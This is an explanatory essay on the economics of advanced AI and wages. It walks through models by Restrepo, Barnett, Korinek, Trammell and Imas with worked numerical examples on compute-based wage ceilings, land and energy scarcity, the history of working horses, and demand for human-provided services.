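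Suppose an AI is better than a solicitor at law but worse at understanding clients, and passes her 100 cases that it can't resolve. (The numbers are invented.) She could resolve 20 of them alone. She and the AI could resolve another 50 together if she explained what the client needed and the AI supplied the law that is too hard for her. Neither can do anything about the last 30. The AI then gets better at understanding clients and resolves 40 of the 100 cases itself, 4 of which she could have resolved alone and 36 of which needed both of them.

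| How they work together | Cases she can help with before | Cases she can help with after |
|---|---|---|
| She must solve the whole case herself | 20 of 100 (20%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| They can combine partial solutions | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

If she has to solve each case herself, the AI's progress makes her time more valuable, because she couldn't have helped with most of the cases it no longer sends her. But if they can combine what they know, that progress makes her time less valuable, because she could have helped with all of them. Progress in law, where the AI was already better, always helps her because it removes cases that were too hard for either of them, so she spends more of her time where she is useful.

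Ide and Talamàs conclude that when people and AI can combine partial solutions, workers may earn most from an AI that is deliberately left poor at what people do well. Developers have little reason to build one, since they are trying to remove those weaknesses. In experiments, people and AI together have often done better than either alone, for instance at diagnosing skin cancer. But these experiments don't show whether the two solved problems that neither could solve separately, so it isn't yet clear which row of the table most jobs resemble.

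The model treats all people as identical and assumes they keep an advantage in one kind of knowledge. If the AI also came to understand clients better than the solicitor does, it would have no reason to send her anything. She could still take cases herself and pass the hard ones to the AI, but the AI could also take cases itself.

### Checking the work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* looks for a lasting human role in checking what AI produces. Having AI do a task gets cheaper as computing does, but checking the result takes human time and experience, which don't get cheaper in the same way. The paper suggests that people took up chatbots and image generators early because they could judge a reply or a picture in seconds. They can't judge a plan that quickly if its results will take ten years to appear.

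The paper sorts work by comparing the cost of automating it with the cost of checking it:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone": machines do it | "Runaway Risk Zone": firms are tempted to use AI unchecked |
| Hard to automate | "Human Artisan Zone": people do it and buyers can judge it | "Pure Tacit Zone": people do it by skill that is hard to explain or judge |

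Short pieces of code belong in the top left. A plumber's repair belongs in the bottom left because it might be hard for a robot to do, but anyone can see whether the pipe still leaks.

This fits METR's finding that AI is weaker where success is hard to measure. Developers train models by rewarding right answers, which is difficult when nobody can quickly check them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that this protection for workers will shrink, however, because AI also makes more things measurable. Pay would fall even for prestigious and complex work once somebody found a reliable way to score it.

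AI might also learn to do the checking. According to the paper, an AI checker trained on material similar to that of the AI it checks will tend to miss the same mistakes, so its approval creates false confidence. This is a good reason not to rely on one model to check a similar one. The argument is weaker for checkers that work differently, such as software that verifies a mathematical proof line by line, or an engineer's load test. People share blind spots too, especially if they trained at the same schools. Human checkers keep their advantage only where they catch mistakes that the best available machine checks miss. Scoring philosophical arguments was still such a case in November 2026.

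Firms may not pay for human checking even where it is valuable. A company that releases unchecked work saves money immediately, while its customers or the public may bear the damage years later. The paper therefore predicts that the number of paid checkers will depend partly on liability law. If courts make a firm pay for its AI's mistakes, the firm has a reason to hire someone to find them, or at least its insurer will want a human signature on the work.

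The supply of good checkers could shrink as well. An accountant learns to spot a suspicious figure by preparing hundreds of ordinary accounts. If AI prepares the accounts, juniors lose the practice that would make them experts. Experts who record their judgement for AI to learn from also help train their own replacements. Simulated practice might replace some of the lost experience. If it doesn't, checkers could become scarce and well paid for a generation, while fewer and fewer people could become one.

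### Who decides what to aim for

Somebody still has to decide what the AI should do. In August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used about three days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, but OpenAI writes that people set research priorities and judge results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents did more of the work at nearly every stage of research between January and August, but that researchers rarely used them for high-level planning.

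One kind of goal-setting is choosing which experiment is most likely to improve a model. This is a skill that AI could eventually learn, because some choices turn out better than others, even if it takes years to find out. AI planning was rare at OpenAI in 2026, but that is evidence about what AI was good at then, or what researchers trusted it with, and it may not stay rare.

The decision whether a town should spend its money on a library or a swimming pool would still belong to the residents, even if an AI could perfectly predict their votes and which building they would later be happier with, because it is their money and their town. Their right to decide doesn't depend on how well they choose, so they wouldn't lose it if an AI could choose better. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the related human role of settling conflicts between values that no formula for success can capture.

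A right to decide doesn't necessarily provide a job, though. Voters, patients and shareholders exercise such rights for a few hours a year, mostly unpaid. People can also delegate these rights, as they do when they let a fund manager choose their investments. Residents might let an AI draw up their town's budget and keep only the power to reject it, which would protect their authority without employing many of them.

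Korinek and Suh consider reserving some paid jobs, such as those of judges and lawmakers, for people. Enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages growing even when machines could do everything. In their simulation, a government that slows automation to maximize wage growth gives up little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of what the economy could have produced. They also doubt that every reserved job would last. If AI judges were demonstrably fairer than human ones, defendants might ask for them. The case for keeping human lawmakers is stronger, because voters elect them to represent their wishes as well as to write good laws, but there are few such jobs (the House of Commons has 650 seats).

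## What people would be paid if computers could do every job

Suppose computers can do everything that anyone does for pay, so people can't stay ahead of AI by moving to harder work. In Restrepo's equation X = L + Q/α, this means that α, the compute needed to match one unit of human work, is finite for every type of work. Restrepo models what people would earn in that case if the world's supply of compute also grew without limit.

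### Work that growth needs

Restrepo suggests farming, energy production, science, logistics and policing as examples of bottleneck work, which growth depends on. People also value *supplementary* work, but the economy could keep growing without more of it, and its price wouldn't rise without limit. His examples include literature, crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, and he suspects that academic economics is supplementary too.

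AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, because people alone can't keep up with growing compute. If only people repaired power lines, an extra hour of repairs would at some point be worth more than the compute needed to do it, and firms would gain by moving some compute into repairs. Supplementary work may never be worth the compute needed to automate it, so people may remain the only ones doing some of it.

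In *Discussion*, a response to the model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that the economy could keep growing without human work even if AI never learned to do every task, as long as it could do enough of them for output to grow without the rest.

### Why output becomes a sum

An invented economy with two kinds of bottleneck work, design and repairs, shows what this does to wages. It has 100 workers, who each do one unit of repairs, and each unit of compute does one unit of design. Output is the square root of repairs times designs:

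output = √(100 × compute)

Here, people and compute make each other more productive. Four times as much compute doubles output. It also doubles the wage, because every repairer has more designs to work with.

AI then learns to do repairs, using four units of compute for each unit of repairs. A worker who does repairs now saves four units of compute, so the 100 workers are equivalent to 400 units. The economy can treat people and computers as one pool, and it produces most by devoting half the pool to each kind of work. That gives

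output = ¼ × (compute + 400)

The multiplication has become an addition. (This formula applies once there are more than 400 units of compute. With less than that, firms do better to use all of it for design.)

| Compute | Output if AI can't do repairs | Wage | Output if AI can do repairs | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
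| 1,600 | 400 | 2 | 500 | 1 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 2,600 | 1 | 4% |

Restrepo proves that the same thing happens for nearly any way of combining different types of work, as long as doubling all of them doubles output. If all work is bottleneck work, output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + compute equivalent of all workers)

where Q is the supply of compute and A is the output that one more unit of it adds, and therefore its price. Korinek's formula for the age of AI had a similar plus sign, which he assumed for the economy as a whole. Restrepo assumes it only within each type of work, and shows that growing compute spreads it to the rest.

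### The ceiling on wages

Once AI does some of the same work as a person, the person's pay follows from the sum:

wage = price of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

In the example, this is ¼ × 4 = 1. An employer who paid a repairer more than 1 could save money by renting four units of compute instead. If repairers earned less than 1, other employers would hire them away and put the four units of compute to better use.

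Most people can do several tasks, and they can earn the most from the one that would take AI the most compute per hour of human work. Suppose a nurse can fill in a form, which would take AI 10 cents of compute, or spend an hour calming a confused patient, which would take it $40. She should leave the forms to the AI, and the most she could be paid is $40 an hour, however cheaply AI fills in forms.

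People in supplementary work that isn't automated earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If replacing a potter's lesson would take $50 of compute, she can't charge more than $50 for it, because above that price AI lessons would be cheaper. In his conference slides, *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo describes this kind of work as stable employment without growing wages.

Wages stay above zero because the compute that could replace a worker always has other uses, but they no longer rise with output. Output grows more than fivefold between the last two rows of the table, while the wage stays at 1 and labour's share falls from 20% to 4%. As compute keeps growing, that share approaches zero.

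Wages stop growing only if no technology improves other than AI and its computers. In a second version of the model, AI also does scientific research, which raises the output of each unit of compute and each worker. Restrepo's formulas then imply that technology and wages grow at g/β, where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Output grows at g + g/β. If compute grew by 10% a year and β were 2, wages would grow by 5% a year and output by 15%. Wages would double about every fourteen years, although labour's share of output would still shrink toward zero.

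The model also assumes that people buy the same mix of things however rich they become, as Thompson and colleagues object, so it leaves out the changes in spending that moved people from farms to services. Richer buyers might well want more of the work that people do. That could raise more workers' pay to its ceiling, but not above it, since buyers would switch to AI whenever it was cheaper and just as good, unless they wanted a human provider for its own sake.

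### Whether workers gain as a group

Restrepo argues that AGI can't make workers as a group poorer than they would be without it, because they could always set up a zone with no AI. Suppose 1,000 workers, a cross-section of every occupation, produced $50 million a year before AI. They could still produce that much in the zone. If they were earning only $40 million outside it, moving them would reduce output outside by $40 million and add $50 million in the zone, so somebody could profit by arranging the move. In a competitive economy nobody leaves such an opportunity unused, so the workers must already be earning at least $50 million, even if the zone is never built.

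The guarantee covers workers' total income, so translators could lose most of theirs as long as other workers gained more. It also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce things. A zone that needed farmland and electricity would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument no longer holds in that case, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of both.

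Another problem is that the proof compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no compute, while today's workers already use a great deal of it. Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" for this reason. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages fall when automation takes over the expert part of a job.

The example economy shows how workers could lose. With 1,600 units of compute, each worker earns 2 before AI can do repairs and 1 afterwards, even though total output rises from 400 to 500. The income of compute owners rises from 200 to 400, which is more than the whole increase in output.

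Moving to a zone wouldn't help these workers. Before AI learned to do repairs, each worker used 16 units of compute to produce output worth 4, paid 2 for the compute and kept 2. The discovery gives compute a valuable new use, which doubles its price, so 16 units now cost 4, as much as the worker produces with them. A worker in the zone does best by renting only 4 units, producing 2, paying 1 and keeping 1, the same as outside. Workers who owned the compute they used would not be worse off after the price rise.

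### Smooth paths and sudden drops

How wages reach the ceiling depends on whether compute or knowledge limits AI. If AI could do repairs from the beginning but compute was scarce, firms would use the compute they had for design. The wage would rise from 0.5 to 1 as compute grew and then stay there, without anyone's pay ever falling.

With more than two tasks, a worker's pay changes less steadily but still without sudden jumps. AI first takes over the tasks that need the least compute. Pay slips for a while as people leave one of these tasks, recovers as they concentrate on the others, and finally levels off at the ceiling. Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout, provided more compute in one part of the economy makes labour more valuable elsewhere. He also finds that science should get extra compute early. In his slides, he adds that demand for compute from a few very valuable uses,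 such as science, could keep AI out of the rest of the economy for some time.

If compute is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate repairs, the wage rises above 1. It might reach 5 before somebody discovers how, and would then drop to 1 at once. The longer the discovery takes, the further the wage falls. Restrepo shows that wages always drop this way when AI learns the last of the tasks that only one group of workers could do, because until then those workers were the only source of something everybody needed.

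Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares the high pay of data-centre builders to these temporary premiums. Construction workers on data centres earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32% more than those on other sites. Their higher pay fits the model, but a shortage of electricians would raise pay in any building boom.

Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit AI in some tasks and knowledge to limit it in others. They cite a 2024 study of jobs that computer vision could already do, which estimated that people would remain the cheaper choice for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also suggest that some tasks might need vastly more compute, and give the example of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI had then scored 16% and the average person 62%. But by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored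 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

### Lower pay in the same job

A repairer whose wage drops from 5 to 1 still has a full day's work, so employment figures wouldn't show the drop. In an example from *Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas and colleagues, a coder who works in a team with writers earns 4.13 and could earn 0.25 outside the industry. Her pay could fall by as much as 94% before she would do better to leave.

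Whether wages fall depends partly on how firms reorganise. Imas and colleagues split the change in wages into a technology effect, the change in what a worker is worth to an existing firm, and a reorganisation effect, which comes from firms changing their size and mix of staff. The two can work in opposite directions. For example, AI might make each editor less valuable to a large newspaper but also make it possible to start many small newspapers that each need an editor.

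Reorganisation also affects how quickly jobs disappear. In the model, people lose jobs gradually when AI agents replace them inside mixed firms, and suddenly when firms made up entirely of AI agents drive human firms out of business. Sudden losses require agents that work well together in large numbers. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, and suggest that poor coordination helps explain why AI had changed employment so little. They present the model's results as consequences of its assumptions, not as forecasts.

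### How small the labour share could become

Restrepo puts an upper limit on labour's share of income in the long run:

labour share ≤ human compute ÷ (human compute + computers' compute)

Human compute is the computing power it would take to replace everybody. He uses rough estimates that one brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. (Lichtenberg gives 10¹⁸ as the total for all human brains, but it is the high estimate for one.) For 8 billion people, the total is between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second.

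Restrepo's figure for all computers is 10²¹, so human compute is between 8,000 and 8 million times larger. The world's computers would have to double 13 times to match the low estimate and 23 times to match the high one. Once they matched human compute, labour's share could be at most 50%. One more doubling would reduce that limit to 33%, five to 3%, and ten to 0.1%.

Restrepo's figure of 10²¹ comes from a count of chips in early 2023, and computers have closed part of the gap since then. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Based on the rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, one H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or twice as many at the lower precision AI companies now often use. The total is therefore between 2 × 10²² and 4 × 10²² operations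 per second, or 20 to 40 times Restrepo's figure. At the higher number, about 8 to 18 doublings remain.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, or doubled roughly every nine months. At that pace, the remaining doublings would take about six to thirteen years. The pace may not last, since most of the growth comes from companies buying more chips. The computation that a dollar buys doubles only about every two and a half years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Thompson and colleagues note that ordinary processors used to get 52% faster every year, but that this rate had fallen to 4% by 2015–2018. They think AI chips will hit the same physical limits.

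Estimates of the brain's computing power are also a poor measure of how much a computer would need to replace a worker. Most of what a brain does, such as keeping balance and recognising faces, has nothing to do with preparing a tax return. A computer may also need very little computing power for tasks that people find hard, such as arithmetic, and a great deal for tasks they find easy, such as walking.

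The ceiling on a worker's wage depends on how much computation it takes to replace them, which is very uncertain. In March 2026 an H100 chip cost about $2.35 an hour to rent. If replacing a worker takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, one chip is enough and the ceiling is $2.35 an hour, which would leave the worker destitute. If it takes 10¹⁸, the job needs a thousand chips and the ceiling is $2,350 an hour, enough to make the worker very rich.

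### Which way the ceiling is moving

The ceiling is a price multiplied by a quantity, and the two have recently moved in opposite directions. Compute itself became more expensive in 2026. Rents for the H100 had been falling, from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025 on an index that Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, cites. But one-year contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports. (The two series measure different kinds of contract, so only the direction of each is meaningful.)

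An old chip normally loses value as better ones appear. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to soaring use of Anthropic's models and open models, and to AI companies spending newly raised money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Noah Smith's argument for well-paid work relies on this scarcity.

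The amount of compute needed for a given result has fallen much faster than rents have risen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later. The rate varies between tests, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold a year, for one mathematics competition, to 1,000-fold.

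These costs already include the price of compute. If rents rise by 40% in a year and the cost of a result still falls 13-fold, AI must be using about an eighteenth as much compute to get that result. Better algorithms can account for much of this reduction. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

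At such a rate, the ceiling on wages can fall from far above a worker's pay to far below it within two years. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and AI could do an hour of the same work for $300. Nobody would use AI at that price, but a year later it would cost $23, and the year after that less than $2.

That calculation applies only where AI can replace the whole hour of work. A benchmark question is usually a small, tidy part of a job, and the ceiling on pay depends on the part that costs the most to do with AI. AI still can't do some parts, and there is no ceiling yet on pay for that work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 its researchers gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from their own organisation, and none met the standard they expect of an employee.

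A 13-fold fall in dollar costs also doesn't mean a 13-fold fall in what a worker can buy. Suppose AI in the example economy needs half as much compute as before for both design and repairs. Each unit of compute then produces twice as much, so its price in goods doubles, and a repairer still earns 1. If AI instead needs a quarter as much compute for repairs but the same amount for design, the repairer's wage falls to 0.5. Workers lose when AI lowers the cost of their own work faster than it lowers the prices of the things they buy. A translator whose fee falls by 90% would be no worse off if rent, food and heating also fell by 90%, but those prices depend on land and energy as well as intelligence.

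## When people and machines compete for land and energy

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group can't end up poorer than they would be without AI, but this result depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. Real workers also need land for housing and food, and energy to heat their homes. Data centres and robot factories need land and energy too. If their owners bid up the price of both, a worker could keep the same job and still be unable to afford food.

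Barnett expects scarcity of this kind to push pay below the *subsistence wage*, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive.

### Adding land to the formula

Wages can fall even in Barnett's first formula, which has only labour and capital, if AI workers multiply faster than buildings and equipment. AI workers could multiply as fast as firms can make chips, while the physical capital they work with might take much longer to build. Barnett points out that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge task.

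This shortage might pass, since AI could also help to build railways and factories. Barnett therefore asks what happens when labour and capital grow together. He imagines copying the whole Earth, with every worker, tool and field. Two identical Earths would produce exactly twice as much as one. Investors can copy the tools, and with AI they can in effect copy the workers, but they can't copy the fields. He adds land, W, to his formula:

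Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

L includes both people and AI workers, and W can stand for any essential resource that investment can't increase. In a competitive economy, the exponents are also the shares of income that go to labour, capital and land.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies labour by 1,000 before capital grows, the wage falls by 94%. Once capital has also grown 1,000-fold, the wage recovers to half its original level. It would recover completely if technology, A, had also doubled.

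| Growth in labour and capital | Growth in output | Wage (originally 1) | Improvement in A needed to keep the wage at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.9-fold | 0.79 | 1.26-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 501-fold | 0.50 | 2-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 251,000-fold | 0.25 | 4-fold |

Land holds wages back only weakly in this example. If labour and capital doubled every year, technology would have to improve by about 7% a year to keep wages steady. That is much faster than in recent decades, but it might be possible if AI did the research. But the result depends heavily on the exponent c. If c were 0.3, a 1,000-fold increase in labour and capital would cut the wage by 87%.

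Better technology also can't restore the amount of land a wage used to rent. After the 1,000-fold expansion, an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before, whether or not A has doubled, because better technology raises rents and wages by the same proportion. The formula has only one product, so it leaves out the effect on food, which takes far more land to produce than software does. Workers would be all right only if farmers found ways to grow food on much less land.

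Korinek describes how scarce land held wages at subsistence before the Industrial Revolution, in what economists call a Malthusian economy, after Thomas Malthus. The growing population then was made up of people rather than machines. In Korinek's simple formula for the age of AI, output can grow without limit as firms build more machines, because the formula leaves out land. Barnett's formula includes it.

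### Why there would be no floor

In a Malthusian economy, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because people died, labour became scarcer and wages rose again. An AI worker needs electricity and hardware instead of food. If these cost less than keeping a person alive, owners can profitably add copies even when wages are too low for a person to live on. Wages stop falling only when they no longer cover the cost of another copy.

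A commenter on *What About The Horses?* illustrates this with a person who needs 100 watts and a better AI worker that needs 10. If the two did equal work, competition could push the wage down to the price of 10 watts, which would buy a tenth of the energy the person needs. The 10-watt worker is hypothetical, and Barnett argues only that AI could eventually produce more per unit of energy than people do, even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, because it wouldn't get tired, lazy or forgetful.

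An economy that priced people out of food could still have customers, because AI's owners could buy land and energy to build more AI. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell argued that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could spend his fortune on himself but prefers to have Meta build more data centres. If most owners instead decided they had enough, the pressure on land would ease.

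### Barnett's odds

In January 2025 Barnett guessed about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages would crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He doesn't seem to have published revised figures since. He allowed for laws that protect workers, customers who prefer human workers, and reluctance to trust AI with management and government. The 20-year figure also reflects his hope that new technology will keep raising pay after AGI arrives.

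None of these numbers comes out of the formula, which has no dates in it. But the formula does show which kind of scarcity could act soonest. Korinek puts pay in advanced countries at about 20 times subsistence. With the exponents in the example and no improvement in technology, wages would fall that far if AI multiplied labour by about 1,800 while capital stayed the same. If capital kept pace and only land was scarce, labour and capital would have to grow about ten-trillion-fold. (With c at 0.3, about 22,000-fold would be enough.)

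A crash by 2045 would therefore more plausibly come from a shortage of factories, roads and power stations than from one of land. Barnett's longer forecast relies more on land and energy, and on innovation eventually slowing.

### The rise and fall of the working horse

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief warned that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses, whose numbers had collapsed over the previous few decades. *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong 2026) quotes a March 2026 article in *The Atlantic* that revived the comparison by asking readers whether they were coal or a horse. Britain burned more coal after engines began to use it more efficiently, but farmers kept fewer horses once engines could do the horses' work.

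For a long time, new technology was good for horses too. According to the essay *learning more from horse employment history*, a horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but goods traffic grew so much that demand for horses held up. Railways then destroyed the coach services that competed with them. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

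The internal combustion engine could eventually do nearly all of a horse's work. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960. The number of horses in towns and mines fell sooner, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

Horses had a comparative advantage in some farm tasks, which kept them in work for decades, but tractors eventually replaced them. Early tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops, and a general-purpose model arrived only in 1924. In 1940, 53% of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while under 5% had only tractors. By 1960 tractors supplied 97% of the pulling power on farms. This history doesn't fit well with Tabarrok's argument that horses did badly because engines were better than them at every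 task by about the same factor, which left horses nothing to specialise in.

Comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work either, because a horse costs money to feed and house. In the essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or do five ton-miles of haulage, and a tractor can plough five acres or do fifty ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor for ten ton-miles of haulage. If those ten ton-miles earn $1 and the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without the horse.

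Horses lost their work even as their food became cheaper. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. But a horse also needed a stable, a vet and a good deal of the farmer's time, and its work was no longer worth even the reduced total cost of keeping it. This history shows that a worker's output can become worth less than its upkeep, but it is weaker evidence for Barnett's mechanism, in which machines make food more expensive.

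In 1915, American horses and mules ate the produce of about 93 million acres of cropland. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres, and farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. Olmstead and Rhode count this as a continuation of the westward expansion of farming, since it gave the country more usable cropland without any new territory.

### What horses lacked

Unlike horses, people own land and shares, buy goods, and can elect governments that tax AI's owners or restrict what those owners buy. These differences matter, but they protect people's incomes, not their wages. A landowner could grow rich from rising rents even if nobody would pay for her work. A tenant with no savings would depend on whatever government support her vote could secure.

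Tabarrok's other differences between people and horses do concern wages. People can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. He also expects AI's owners to spend their money on things that people can produce, whereas the income from mechanised farming mostly went to things that horses couldn't provide. But using new technology protects a worker's pay only while AI can't use the same technology more cheaply. His point about spending holds up longer if buyers care that a person does the work. Something similar happened with horses on a small scale. The United States had 5.3 million of them in 1999, and people kept almost all of them for recreation.

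### Smith's proposal to limit data centres

Smith uses the example of horses to show the limit of his argument. The supply of chips limits only AI, he writes, but people and AI both need energy. If firms could always turn more energy into more compute, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel, electricity or even food. Similar things have happened without AI. Farming companies use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short of water, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

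He concludes that the real economic danger of AI is that it could take too much land and energy. He therefore supports limits on data centres, though these might stop short of the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

But when American states began to stop construction, Smith objected. New York paused new data centres in July 2026 and Texas followed in August, and in a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed having them built in their area. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, on his blog Noahpinion, Smith calls the concern about energy "very real", since data centres already use more than 7% of American electricity. He thinks the concern about water is mistaken for now, because data centres reuse most of their water. He still favours limits in the long run, but thinks bans now would cut off the main source of American growth.

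Smith also mentions protecting people by sharing out the income from AI. The land example suggests that this could sacrifice much less output than limiting growth. If a government stopped labour and capital from growing more than tenfold, the wage would be 0.79 instead of 0.50, but output would be 7.9 instead of 501. Without the limit, landowners alone would receive about 50, more than 80 times what all workers together earned before AI. A modest tax on rents could more than make up for the fall in wages.

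Limits make more sense if people don't trust governments to keep sharing the money, or if money can't buy enough food because too little farmland is left. Protecting farmland and household energy directly would address the food shortage, and would probably cost less than restricting AI in general.

### What could happen in the next few decades

Barnett himself thinks innovation could keep wages rising for many years. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell (2025) works out what has to be true for wages to fall. He assumes that machines are plentiful and can make everything people consume, and that technology doesn't separately make people more productive. The effect on wages then depends on whether people and machines still make each other more productive, and on what happens to output when labour and capital both double.

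| If labour and capital double, output... | People and machines still complement each other | They are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | wages could rise or fall | wages fall |
| exactly doubles | wages rise | wages could rise or fall |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Scarce land puts the economy in the top row. Trammell thinks this effect is weak now because only a small share of income goes to the owners of natural resources. He considers the middle row a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's. Barnett commented that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. They disagree mainly about how likely those conditions are.

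Autor and Kausik (2026) also assume the middle row. They prove that automation can raise wages while reducing labour's share of income, provided that share starts above a level that depends on the amount of capital per worker. Their result is useful for thinking about the coming years, but it doesn't answer Barnett's argument about land, because they assume that no resource is fixed.

Wages could also fall without any shortage of land. Trammell describes an economy where firms can put equipment in workplaces with people or in fully automated ones. As the automated workplaces improve, firms move equipment there, leaving workers with fewer tools. If equipment earns a third of the income in human workplaces, a fourfold improvement in automated production leads firms to withdraw seven-eighths of the workers' equipment, and wages halve. To keep wages steady, the technology that helps workers would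 have to improve half as fast as the automated kind. *Learning more from horse employment history* describes a similar model and warns that workers would eventually become obsolete if their technology improved by 1% or 2% a year and robots improved by 10% or more.

The supply of land and energy isn't completely fixed over this period either. Firms can build power stations, and farmers can raise yields, as they did with tractors. Restrepo expects AI to help with both. In Barnett's formula, if usable land and energy also grew 1,000-fold, wages wouldn't fall. Even slower growth would reduce how much technology has to improve to keep wages from falling. But new power stations take years to build, so households could face high electricity bills long before the world reaches a physical limit.

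### The distant limit

Barnett thinks that neither innovation nor new supplies of energy can overcome scarcity forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He thinks the world is still a long way from the limits of technology. But once innovation slows, adding more AI workers would lower wages, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution. Space travel would only delay this, since the solar system's land and energy are also limited.

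How soon such limits matter depends on how fast the economy grows. An economy takes about 234 years to grow 1,000-fold at 3% a year, but only about 26 years at 30%. Barnett's forecast for 2125 is plausible only if AI makes growth much faster than it is today. Such growth would use up land and energy sooner, but it would also make their owners far richer. Rents don't depend on continued innovation, so landowners could still live well even if wages fell below subsistence.

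## Work that is valued because a person does it

Someone without land or shares would need to sell something that machines can't supply, and one candidate is human involvement. A robot may one day play the violin perfectly, but it can't give a concert by a human violinist. Imas uses the term *relational sector* for goods and services that buyers value more because a person provides them.

A preference for human doctors would help the doctor whose fee fell to $10, the most she could charge when patients compared her with AI on results alone. If patients would pay $100 extra to see a person, she could charge $110, and cheaper AI could push her fee no lower than $100. Her income would then depend on how many patients have this preference and whether they keep it.

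### From cheap goods to human services

Before industrialisation, people often knew the weaver who made their shirt and the baker who made their bread. Factories separated the product from its maker, which made goods cheap and workers replaceable. Imas expects AI to complete this separation for most goods, and thinks this will increase demand for goods that are still connected to the person who made them.

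As AI makes standardised goods cheaper, people will have money left over. If the pattern that Comin and colleagues found continues, they will spend much of it on different things. Imas expects these to be, more and more, things whose value depends partly on who provides them, such as lessons from a teacher who knows the pupil. Buyers don't want a machine to do this work, so it will stay expensive, and Baumol's cost disease will further raise its share of spending.

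He bases this on the critic René Girard's idea that people want things partly because other people want them. This desire has no obvious limit. If human-made goods satisfy it better than machine-made ones, spending on them could keep growing long after people have all the ordinary goods they can use.

Imas thinks that labour's share of income may well fall, but not to zero. Suppose households spend $80 of every $100 on standardised goods and $20 on human services, and that 60% of the spending on goods and 90% of the spending on services goes to wages. Labour's share is then 66%. Now suppose AI makes the goods without workers, and households cut their spending on them to $40. Spending on human services triples to $60, yet labour's share falls to 54%. Imas also limits his prediction to rich countries, since poorer countries that depend on exporting manufactured goods could lose their customers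 to automated factories.

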